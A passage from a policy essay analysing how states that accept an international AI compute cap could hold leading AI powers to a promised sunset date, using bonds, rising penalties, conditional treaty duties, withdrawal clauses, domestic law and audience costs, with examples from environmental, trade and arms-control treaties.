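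After three rounds, members of some groups could set their own targets, approve them by majority vote and choose whether to join the agreement. In some of these groups, members who exceeded their targets automatically paid 8 for each extra unit. Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but they had pledged too little for production to fall. An AI leader could likewise promise too little by posting an enormous bond behind a date 30 years away or a condition that nobody could meet. Restricted states should therefore settle the date and the condition before they discuss the size of the bond.

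These experiments are weak evidence about governments. The Singapore participants earned an average of about US$8 for half an hour, and they knew the payoffs, which a government deciding on an AI cap would not. Most importantly, software deducted the penalty, so participants could not avoid it by threatening whoever imposed it. The results give some reason to think that people respond to a loss they are certain to suffer, but the main difficulty with a great power is making the loss certain.

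A leader may also refuse to post a bond. *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, a survey of experiments by Dannenberg and Gallier, found that almost all such arrangements improve cooperation once players adopt them, but players often don't, and cost is one of the main reasons.

### Penalties that grow with delay

A single fine does little to shorten a delay that has already begun. Suppose an opportunistic leader gains 2 units a month from delay, for up to 50 months, and is certain to pay a fine of 50 units for missing the sunset. The fine deters delays shorter than 25 months, but the full 50 months would earn the leader 100 units. Once the leader has paid the fine, it has no reason to end the delay early.

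Suppose instead that the penalty is 1 in the first month, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. In the third month the penalty exceeds the leader's gain from delay, so the leader stops after at most two months. A flat charge of 3 a month would also work, but to set it the drafters would have to know roughly how much the leader gained. If the gain were 6 a month, the flat charge would fail, while the rising penalty would still end the delay after about six months.

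A rising penalty also costs a sincere leader less. A leader that needed six months to fix a dangerous flaw would pay 21 in total rather than 50. But a deposit of 50 would cover only nine full months, after which the leader could keep delaying for free. The agreement could prevent this by ending the cap when the bond runs out.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how a state can escape a penalty that applies only to members. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) raises the question of whether such penalties would bring a country back into compliance. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Del Ponte and colleagues note that a country could also have put off the penalty indefinitely. An AI bond should therefore stay with the holder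 if the leader leaves the agreement before the sunset.

WTO remedies can reward delay. A state that loses a dispute normally gets up to 15 months to change its policy. If it doesn't, the winner may raise trade barriers in proportion to the continuing harm, but usually gets nothing for the harm already done. In March 2002, the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. It lost its final appeal in November 2003 and lifted the tariffs in December, before anyone had retaliated. The tariffs had protected American steelmakers for about 21 months, and the exporters received no compensation.

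Under the same rules, an AI leader could keep a cap in place through two years of litigation and a 15-month grace period. At 2 units a month, it would gain 78 units and then comply without paying a penalty. Counting the penalty from the promised date, however long the case took, would remove this incentive to prolong the litigation.

### Paying to extend

A bond large enough to deter an opportunistic leader from extending the limits may also deter a sincere one that has found a real danger. The parties could instead let a leader keep the limits for as long as it paid the restricted states a set yearly price. Suppose each year of delay costs the restricted states 16. An opportunistic leader gains 20 a year from delay, while a sincere leader gains nothing privately but values the extra safety at 40. A price of either 18 or 30 a year would more than cover the restricted states' loss, but both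 leaders would extend at 18, and only the sincere one would at 30.

A price for delay distinguishes a sincere leader from an opportunistic one only if it is higher than the opportunistic leader's private gain and lower than the sincere leader's safety benefit. If the private gain were 50 a year, an opportunistic leader would pay any price that a sincere one would. Charging the leader's companies all their extra profits would cancel the commercial gain, but accountants can't calculate the value of a military lead.

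A sincere leader may also value safety at much less than 40, because most of the benefit goes to other countries. If its own share were 10, it would let the cap rise despite the danger rather than pay 30. The independent body could solve this by refunding 80 percent of the price, or 24, if it later finds the danger was real. Suppose the body refunds a sincere leader nine times in ten and mistakenly refunds an opportunistic leader one time in five. The sincere leader then expects to pay 8.4 for a benefit of 10 and extends, while the opportunistic leader expects to pay 25.2 for a gain of 20 and doesn't.

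Requiring payment for a broken promise may make breaking it more acceptable. *Compensation and Incentives to Breach*, a working paper from the Free University of Berlin, notes that people tend to honor agreements even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. In its experiment, participants were more willing to abandon a partner for a more profitable deal when the partner would receive compensation. If states react the same way, a payment could reduce R. Suppose the leader pays 10 for an extension but keeps 20 units of cooperation that it would have lost by stalling openly. The payment then reduces the leader's loss from delay by 10 units.

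The restricted states also have to trust the leader to pay. *Side payments* finds that payments between governments could in theory help a small group of states with strong climate policies to grow, at a cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But it warns that they face political obstacles and are hard to make credible. An AI agreement could require a year's payment in advance and let the cap rise if the money did not arrive.

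### Collecting from a great power

No court can force Washington or Beijing to hand over a penalty. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, notes that a penalty must be large enough to deter a state and sufficiently certain to be imposed. Certainty is usually harder to achieve with a great power, so whoever would collect the penalty should hold the asset before the dispute begins.

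After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, which they could do because the money was already in their financial systems. But Russia fought on for years, even though these governments were far stronger than most restricted states would be. Much of the money was in Belgium, which in 2025 resisted plans to use it for Ukraine, partly because it feared having to repay Russia later. A small country holding a bond posted by the United States or China would have similar fears.

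The agreement could require the holder to keep the bond unless the independent body certified that the leader had lifted the limits. Even a frightened holder could then withhold the money by doing nothing. A bond posted by the United States should not be in dollars, because most dollar payments pass through banks that it can control. Gold stored in several countries would be safer.

Top-ups are harder to enforce than the first deposit. When Iran and the United States settled the Tehran hostage crisis in 1981, $1 billion of Iran's money went into an account to pay awards to American claimants. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid many claims, but Iran stopped refilling it in the 1990s. An AI bond that relied on top-ups to keep pace with G could fail in the same way. The original deposit should therefore be large enough that the threat of losing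 it deters missed top-ups.

A weaker state can sometimes collect without holding a deposit. Brazil won a WTO case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate, under some conditions by suspending American intellectual property rights. The next year the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year while it kept the subsidies, in effect paying for an extension. The United States stopped the payments in 2013 and settled the case a year later for another $300 million. Even with a large market and a ruling in its favor, Brazil's annual payment was less than a three-hundredth of the $50 billion bond in the example.

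## Tying the restricted states' duties to the leaders' performance

Brazil could make the United States pay because it could withhold something American companies valued. Restricted states can likewise withhold their own compliance. They would accept certain duties as conditional obligations, which would lapse if the leaders stopped delivering the computing access, money or scheduled relaxation they promised.

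Tying restricted states' duties to a leader's performance raises R, the future cooperation the leader loses by stalling. In the running example, the leader expects to gain 50 from stalling, and R is 20. If stalling also freed restricted states from duties worth 40 to the leader, R would rise to 60 and the leader would lift the limits. If those duties were worth 5, R would rise only to 25 and the leader would still stall.

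Conditional duties therefore work only if the restricted states' compliance matters to the leaders. For some states it clearly does, since Scher and colleagues think the next developer could catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China stopped. A state with few chips and a small market has much less to withhold. A leader might also satisfy the largest restricted state and ignore the rest, so if a leader fails any restricted state, the agreement should release all of them from the same duties.

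### Three environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has easier terms for developing countries. *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme, allowed those with low consumption of these chemicals to delay the first cuts by ten years. Paragraph 5 adds that their compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial help and technology transfer.

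The protocol's next two paragraphs turn this into a procedure. A developing country that has taken every practicable step and still can't comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The parties must consider the notice at their next meeting and decide what to do. Until then, nobody may start the non-compliance procedure against that country.

This protection doesn't last long. The parties meet once a year, and it continues only if they decide to extend it. If they can't reach consensus, an extension needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so the richer countries can block it as a group.

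The UN climate convention and the Convention on Biological Diversity, both from 1992, have similar wording. Under Article 4(7) of the climate convention and Article 20(4) of the biodiversity convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation" of developed countries' commitments on money and technology. Neither article provides for a notice, a deadline or protection from complaints. A lawyer could also read "will depend" as either a condition or a prediction.

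In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year for climate action by 2020, but by the OECD's count they didn't reach that figure until 2022. Article 4(7) gave developing countries an argument during the delay, but it didn't specify any duty they could reduce in response. The link is even weaker in the NPT, where the other states' duties don't depend on whether the nuclear powers keep their promise to negotiate on disarmament.

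### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol's rich members had good reason to pay. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund, and their growing industries could have undone much of the benefit of cuts elsewhere. UNEP's *Article 10* requires the fund and related aid to cover all the agreed extra costs of developing countries' compliance.

The *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* shows how the prospect of rising consumption in developing countries strengthened the case for paying them. UNEP's executive director said at the 1993 meeting that these countries' consumption had risen by 54 percent, and called for bold decisions on more assistance. The increase was not necessarily a breach, because the countries were still in their ten-year grace period.

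The fund's money was never entirely secure. UNEP's *Annex V* reproduces a declaration, made after the 1992 Rio conference, in which ten developing countries, including China, India and Brazil, expressed concern about the fund's "critical financial situation". Refindustry, a trade publication, reports that some delegations at a more recent meeting questioned whether contributions were binding, though the parties then agreed on further support.

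Even so, the fund has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and provided $4.5 billion in grants, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Developing countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2010, and almost all did. Scientists later detected new emissions of one of them, CFC-11, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Those emissions fell again after 2018.

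For the next group of chemicals, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), developing countries had to freeze consumption at its 2009–2010 average in 2013, then cut it to 10 percent below that average in 2015, 35 percent below in 2020 and 67.5 percent below in 2025. In 2030 it has to reach zero, apart from a small allowance for uses such as servicing old equipment. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), these countries are ahead of the required cuts. But the agency, a campaign group, is concerned that their reported production has exceeded their reported consumption every year since 2014, by a total of about one and a half times their latest annual consumption.

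The fund probably helped, but it was not the only cause. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and the chemical industry developed substitutes that it could sell. Developing countries do not appear to have used the notice procedure to suspend their duties, so there is little evidence of how well it would work in a serious dispute.

Paying also cost the richer countries little. The fund gave $4.5 billion in grants over more than three decades, less than a twentieth of the $108 billion that the earlier estimate suggests two AI companies might gain from a four-year delay. A leader in AI would have to help its competitors as well as pay them, so restricted states would need to withhold much more than developing countries did.

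### Suspension after a breach

If an AI agreement didn't mention conditional duties, restricted states could still turn to the general law of treaties. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention (FCDO, 1980) lets parties respond to a material breach, defined as repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose.

A leader that kept a cap for an extra year would argue that the treaty's purpose was safety and that the cap's end date was a minor detail. Restricted states would answer that they had signed only because of that date. The drafters could settle this dispute in advance by declaring each promised step essential to the treaty's purpose.

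Article 60 also limits who may respond. The other parties can suspend or end the whole treaty only if they all agree, so one ally of the stalling leader could block this. A state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the leader. That works better for a tariff concession than for a compute cap, because a state can't exceed the cap toward only one country. A third rule fits best. It lets any other party suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, though a leader could dispute whether one missed date does that.

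The procedure for suspending duties is slow. A state normally has to give at least three months' notice. If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement, and either can start conciliation only after another 12 months. Conciliation produces no binding decision. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. Article 60 allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach, so an AI agreement could replace this procedure with a faster one.

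### A staged schedule

A better agreement would match each step the leaders owe with a duty of the restricted states that lapses if the leaders miss that step. In a hypothetical schedule, the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and ends after five years.

| Year | What the leaders must deliver | Restricted states' duty that lapses if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agreed number of computing hours for approved uses | Charging no special tax on the leaders' AI companies |
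| 2 | Places for researchers in leading laboratories | Opening public contracts to those companies |
| 3 | Chips for a first large data center | Limiting the construction of data centers |
| 4 | A rise in the cap to 10^25 FLOP | Limiting stockpiles of AI chips |
| 5 | The end of the cap | Enforcing the leaders' AI patents |

Restricted states may respond in proportion to the shortfall. If the leaders deliver 80 percent of the computing hours, restricted states may charge 20 percent of the tax. The exemption returns when the leaders deliver the rest.

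In the running example, the leader's gain of 100 from delay comes to 20 per step, so an even chance of gaining that 20 is worth 10. If the five duties are together worth 40 to the leader, it loses 8 from the lapsed duty when it misses a step, and another 4 from the 20 units of cooperation it would lose anyway. This total loss of 12 exceeds the expected gain of 10, so the leader delivers. As with other staged promises, the calculation fails if one step accounts for most of the gain, unless the duty paired with that step is also worth more.

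Small penalties are also easier to believe. A restricted state that expects to come out 30 ahead won't end the agreement over a loss of 2 from a few late chips, so if ending it is the state's only response, the leader can keep making small cuts. But the state would gladly collect a small tax. Iran made a similar choice when it reduced its compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal in steps.

Proportional responses also guard against mistakes. If there is a 5 percent chance each quarter that a delivered step looks like a missed one, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 64 percent. An agreement that ended at the first apparent miss would therefore probably collapse by accident.

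### When the sides dispute the facts

Suppose the leaders report that they have delivered all the computing hours, but the restricted states say 5 percent were useless because the machines kept failing. The restricted states charge part of the tax. The leaders believe they kept their promise, so they see the tax as a breach and cut the next delivery. The restricted states then respond to that cut.

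Whether a dispute escalates depends on the size of each response. If each side makes a cut 25 percent larger than the last one it suffered, the initial 5 percent cut grows into a complete breakdown after 14 responses, or three and a half years if they come quarterly. If each response is 20 percent smaller, the dispute fades. In the example, the smaller response still deters stalling, but barely, because the leader loses 10.4 by missing a whole step, against an expected gain of 10.

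A leader could also start such a dispute on purpose. It could miss a minor delivery, wait for the restricted states to respond, and then cite their response as evidence that they can't be trusted with larger models.

The independent body could interrupt the spiral by ruling on each dispute within 30 days. Companies would pay any disputed tax into escrow until it ruled. The leaders would have to prove delivery, because they hold the computing records, and restricted states would have to let inspectors see their own machines. Once the body approved a response, the leaders could neither retaliate against it nor use it as a reason to delay the sunset. This protects restricted states only if the body is independent, because a leader that controlled its rulings could block their responses as well as withhold the promised deliveries.

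### Duties that should never lapse

The main objection to conditional duties is that relaxing safety rules punishes everyone. If a restricted state responded to a leader's missed delivery by leaving model weights unguarded or hiding accidents, it would endanger its own people too. The leader might doubt that the state would carry out such a threat, and if the state did, the leader would have a much better argument for keeping the cap.

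Treaty law already exempts some duties from this kind of retaliation. Under Article 60, states can't respond to a breach by suspending humanitarian provisions that protect people, such as bans on reprisals. An AI agreement could similarly list duties that stay in force after any breach, including the cap, inspections, security for model weights and incident reporting.

Suspending the duties in the schedule is much less dangerous, because taxes, contracts and patents affect the leaders' profits but leave the cap in place. These duties are also easy to restore, since a state can refund a tax but can't recall a dangerous model once someone has copied it. The Vienna Convention requires parties to avoid acts that would obstruct a suspended treaty's resumption.

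Data centers and chip stockpiles are harder cases. Letting restricted states build them would lower G, because a leader gains less from delay if its rivals are using the time to prepare. But a state could use a finished data center for a secret training run above the cap, so permission to build should depend on continued inspections.

However, harmless duties may be worth little to the leaders. If they were worth 20 rather than 40, R would be only 40, and a leader that expected to gain 50 would still stall. A bond with an expected forfeit of a little over 10 would make up the difference. A bond is safer than threatening to break the cap, but it brings back the problem of collecting from a great power.

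### Leaving the agreement

If the leaders keep stalling after all the matched duties have lapsed, restricted states can threaten to withdraw. That threat matters only if leaving would make them better off, and the two AI drafts with withdrawal terms differ sharply on this.

Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, less than most of the 86 international agreements in one survey require. The withdrawal clause is mainly meant to let signatories respond if a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to compete with them. Without that risk, Finke wouldn't recommend a clause at all. But a restricted state that withdrew on these terms would keep its chips, so threatening to withdraw could also put pressure on a leader that was stalling.

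Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and lose its large chip clusters. *Article XV* of the If Anyone Builds It web version also requires the state to help the treaty's agency certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

Suppose a restricted state under a stalled cap could gain 15 by leaving and training its own models. Under Finke's terms, the leaders have reason to take its threat to leave seriously. Under MIRI's terms, the state would lose chips worth, say, 10 and still not be free to train, so the leaders could ignore the threat. MIRI's rule may be sensible for safety, but it would leave the restricted states almost entirely dependent on penalties short of withdrawal.

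Both drafts tie withdrawal to extraordinary events, so states could dispute whether a missed sunset qualifies. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) traces this wording to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. An early American and British draft of that treaty expressly allowed a party to leave if another failed to meet its obligations. The Soviet Union preferred a more general formula, which the NPT later adopted.

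In 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal, then cancelled it one day before it took effect, after negotiations with the United States had begun. In 2003, it claimed that the earlier notice period still counted, so it needed to wait only one more day. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT, consider the reasons it gave both times inadequate. An AI agreement should name a missed sunset as a ground for withdrawal and make the notice period start again if a state cancels its notice and later renews it.

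The agreement could also have two sets of exit terms. A state could leave on four months' notice and keep its chips if the independent body found that a leader had missed the sunset by more than a year. Otherwise, a state that left would have to accept the MIRI terms. This would restore some bargaining power to restricted states without making it easy to leave simply to race.

Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty shows what can happen when a state dislikes unequal limits and the agreement has no schedule for changing them. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of replacement battleships and similar large warships but allowed Japan only 315,000, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on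 many of their Pacific islands. The head of Japan's delegation also saw an advantage in making the Americans reduce their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

A party could end the treaty by giving two years' notice, but no earlier than 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice less than 13 years after signing, although Finke's appendix places it at the end of a "24-year period". In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) confirmed that Washington had received the notice on 29 December 1934 and that the limits would remain in force for two more years.

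The other powers had never promised to raise Japan's limit, so Japan did not accuse them of breaking a promise. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system and replace the treaty with a "just, fair" agreement. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. Hull replied that states with different defensive needs could have equal security without equal fleets.

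The notice period gave the parties time to bargain, but they couldn't settle this disagreement, and Japan left the London naval conference in January 1936. Its ambassador had promised that Japan did not intend to expand its navy. In November 1937, less than a year after the limits ended, Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, compared with the 35,000 the treaty had allowed.

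## Ratification, domestic law and public opinion in the leading states

A leading state can also bind itself through its own laws and politics. This lowers q if a legislature has to approve an extension, and raises F if voters punish a broken promise. Restricted states would not have to collect anything from a great power, but they would have to rely on people inside the leading state, who may like the limits.

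### An accord without legal force

A signed document may commit its signatories to little. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, has the force of neither a law nor an executive order, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The article compares it with the agreements that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States negotiates with companies when a foreign investment may threaten national security. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

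The accord describes the controls and audits that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt. A government lawyer would remove both words, because nobody could prove that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The accord uses "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards. Homeland Security Newswire adds that the accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons for testing frontier capabilities.

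A leader could never clearly break a sunset that reads "we believe the cap should end once it is safe". "The cap ends on 1 January 2032" is better, even where no court will enforce it, because anyone can check the date. But a promise that rests on one president's authority may not outlast that president. Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

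### The Senate's two-thirds vote

In American law, a treaty is an agreement that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The president can also make a congressional-executive agreement, which needs a simple majority in both houses, or a sole executive agreement, which rests on the president's own powers. Congress usually authorizes congressional-executive agreements in advance through a general statute. International law treats all three as binding treaties.

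Presidents mostly avoid seeking Senate approval for international agreements. The Senate approved only 19 treaties during the Obama administration (Nyarko, *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, early draft), while Obama concluded 524 executive agreements in his first term alone (published version, 2019).

Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need votes from both parties. This makes a promised sunset more credible, because a president from either party would inherit a commitment that some of their own party's senators had supported. It also makes the treaty harder to ratify, and winning enough votes can require large concessions. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, after the Obama administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. In 1999, it rejected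 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 votes in favor.

Senators who wanted to preserve the American lead in AI could demand permanent chip controls in exchange for their votes. They could also attach a condition that the cap ends only when the president certifies that China has complied, which would create another way to delay the sunset. Restricted states should therefore take on no duties until the leading states have ratified the sunset unchanged.

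Joining a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, but a president may be able to withdraw without Congress. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. Trump later left the Iran nuclear deal in a similar way, though the Senate had never approved it as a treaty. Nyarko cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway's argument that presidents would find it harder to withdraw unilaterally from a congressional-executive agreement than from a treaty. Others doubt this because a president could use a withdrawal clause whatever the agreement's form, and 70 percent of agreements in one sample have such clauses. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, though the NATO law is untested.

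Such a law would do more to protect the computing access and money that leading states had promised than to protect the end date. A leading state that wants to prolong the cap has no reason to leave the agreement that imposes it.

### Do treaties last longer than other agreements?

Nyarko tested whether the extra effort of making a treaty helps an agreement last longer. Nyarko recorded when each agreement dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the US State Department's annual list. The draft used 7,966 treaties and executive agreements listed between 1982 and 2012. It applied survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an agreement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

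Treaties were less likely to end. The difference remained after Nyarko controlled for factors including the president, the subject, the partner country and divided government. The published article compares treaties only with congressional-executive agreements and again finds treaties more durable.

The difference between the yearly rates at which treaties and executive agreements end matters less for a short promise than for a long one. Suppose, with invented rates, that 2 percent of treaties and 4 percent of executive agreements end each year. After 30 years, 55 percent of the treaties would survive but only 29 percent of the executive agreements. After five years, 90 percent of the treaties and 82 percent of the executive agreements would survive, so a restricted state waiting for a five-year sunset would raise the promise's chance of surviving by less than ten percentage points if it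 insisted on a treaty.

Treaties may last for reasons other than their legal form. Nyarko's draft attributes their durability to the political difficulty of winning the Senate's consent, which a president would take on only for a promise worth keeping. If so, the treaty signals a commitment that already exists. Presidents may also choose treaties for subjects on which the parties agree anyway, in which case an AI deal with little support would gain nothing from being called a treaty. To separate these explanations, researchers would need similar agreements that took different forms for reasons unrelated to the president's commitment.

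Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, makes the more basic objection that Nyarko ignores how long the parties meant each agreement to last, so an agreement that ends on schedule looks like a failure in the data. In a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' collection, Koremenos found that most had a limited duration by design. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date and to deal with subjects where the gains from cooperation could shift unpredictably. Some of the gap may therefore come from executive agreements that ended when the parties intended.

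The 1962 International Coffee Agreement is the example from Koremenos that most resembles an AI sunset. It gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African states, whose production was growing fast, wanted quotas that could change. Both groups accepted a limited term because they could tolerate the quotas for a few years and then bargain again. They changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

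An end date made the coffee agreement acceptable to states that expected their position to improve. The African states kept growing coffee under the quotas and could point to their larger production at the next negotiation, but a state under a compute cap may have much less to point to after waiting.

Nyarko's measure also doesn't show whether the parties kept their promises. A treaty can stay on the State Department's list for decades while one party ignores its most important clause. A restricted state needs the leading state to keep its promise on a particular date, and a durable treaty with a vague sunset could even prolong the restriction.

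### Laws that lapse and laws that need repeal

The leading state also has to enforce the limits at home, usually through a statute. As with the treaty, it matters whether the statute lapses by default on the sunset date or continues until Congress repeals it.

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 60% chance of wanting to keep the limits, and decide independently. Ignoring veto overrides, a new law needs all three to agree, so a statute that expires unless renewed has about a 22% chance (0.6³) of continuing. A permanent statute ends only if all three want it to, which has about a 6% chance (0.4³), so the limits have about a 94% chance of continuing. In the running example, replacing the permanent statute with the expiring one cuts the expected gain from stalling from 94 to 22, just above the 20 units of cooperation that the leader would lose.

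The benefit of a lapsing statute depends on disagreement between the branches. If one party controlled all three branches and they always voted alike, the limits would continue with a probability of 0.6 under either law. A lapsing statute is therefore a weaker safeguard when the sunset date arrives under a united government that favors the limits.

Congress does let popular restrictions lapse. In 1994, it banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. When the ban came up for renewal in 2004, polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it, and President Bush had said he would sign an extension. Congress never sent him one, so the ban ended.

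The statute behind US export controls expired in 2001, but presidents kept the controls for another 17 years by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually. In 2018, Congress replaced the statute with one that has no end date. A sunset on chip controls would therefore need a law that ends this permanent authority on the promised date and stops the president from using emergency powers to continue the controls.

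Courts could help enforce a sunset if the law gave someone a right to sue. After the sunset date, for example, a foreign buyer could ask a judge to order the government to issue a chip license. American law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, however, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A ruling by the treaty's independent body would not be enough by itself either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts as domestic law, because the treaties behind it needed a statute to give it that effect.

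Congress can also override a treaty or repeal a right to sue with a later statute, but the government may still have to pay damages. In 1996, the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks that had taken over failing competitors in return for favorable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. A government could similarly sign contracts to supply chips after the sunset and agree to pay damages if the law changed. Those damages would work like a bond, and a domestic court would decide whether the government owed them.

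These arrangements are less useful in China, where the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts. A Chinese law with an end date would show what the leadership intended when it passed the law, but the leadership could extend the deadline without persuading anyone independent of the Party.

### The price of breaking a public promise

Public promises may restrain leaders even when no court can hold them to their word. An audience cost is the political damage leaders suffer at home for going back on a public commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, the longer the public confrontation lasts, the more a leader loses by backing down. The leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back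 down, and the opponent knows this. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than other states.

These costs are hard to observe directly because leaders who fear them avoid making promises they might break. The political scientist Michael Tomz therefore used survey experiments, published in 2007, in which he told more than a thousand American adults about a country invading its neighbor. In one version, the president stayed out from the start. In others, the president threatened to stop the invasion and then did nothing. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motives and strength, and whether the invasion affected American interests.

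About a third of respondents disapproved of the president who stayed out without making a threat, compared with about half when the president had made an empty threat, a gap of roughly 16 percentage points. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the gap reflects disapproval of the broken threat rather than of the outcome. When Tomz asked people for their reasons, they tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

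If a leader valued each point of disapproval at 2 units, 16 points would raise F to 32. With the 20 units of lost cooperation, the leader would lose 52 units by stalling and expect to gain 50, and so would lift the limits. The rate of 2 units per point is invented, and Tomz tested threats of war, so even this narrow margin in favor of keeping the promise may not carry over to a promise about AI.

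Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They point out that Tomz's survey told respondents directly about the broken threat, which news coverage might not do. Leaders also rarely commit themselves clearly. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, found no case in which a threat created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified grave consequences, which left them a way out.

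The public usually cared more about the policy itself than about whether leaders were consistent. In 1898, during a dispute with France over Fashoda, on the Nile, the British government published its uncompromising letters to the French, which seemed to make it harder to back down. But the British public and several ministers had demanded a hard line before the letters appeared, so Prime Minister Salisbury would have suffered politically for retreating anyway. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. By the same reasoning, voters who opposed lifting AI limits would be unlikely to punish a leader for keeping them.

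A leader who wants to stall can also claim that circumstances have changed, and the most likely excuse is new information about dangerous AI systems, whether or not it is true. Snyder and Borghard cite experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when a president pointed to new information that made backing down sensible. In the running example, halving the audience cost from 32 to 16 would reduce the total to 36, and the leader would stall.

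Critics of this evidence could object that audience costs can't be observed when they are most effective, because leaders who expect punishment keep their word. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders sometimes abandon threats, and that researchers can observe what happens to those leaders. Their evidence concerns threats in crises, and they deliberately exclude promises. A promise with a date gives a leader less room for excuses than a vague threat, but it comes due years later, when a different leader may be in office.

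### Audience costs in China

Voters can punish a leader for breaking a promise only if they learn about it. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience cost theory therefore implicitly requires a free press. China has no free press, but research there has still found signs of audience costs. In two survey experiments described in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction in territorial disputes when their government had explicitly threatened force. Other experiments in China found that broken commitments also drew disapproval, mainly from people worried about the country's reputation.

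The government can limit the damage. Citizens in the first set of experiments approved of vague threats even when the government did not carry them out. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) surveyed Chinese reactions to an imaginary conflict with Japan and found that leaders might calm the public by, for example, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing the economic costs of war. American military threats could have the opposite effect and make it harder for China to back down. An American threat over a missed sunset might likewise make delay more popular in China.

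Autocrats may also fear other members of the elite. Some political scientists argue that these elites can impose audience costs if they have the incentive and ability to act together and foreign governments can see that they might. On this measure, most autocracies appear to do about as well as democracies in military disputes. But Xi has concentrated power in his own hands, and China abolished its two-term presidential limit in 2018, so restricted states would struggle to identify anyone who could punish him for stalling.

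### When voters and companies want the limits to stay

A public promise to lift the limits restrains a leader only if voters care more about a broken promise than about keeping the limits. Polls suggest that American voters may not. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological competitiveness, about 80 percent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development. About as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be built.

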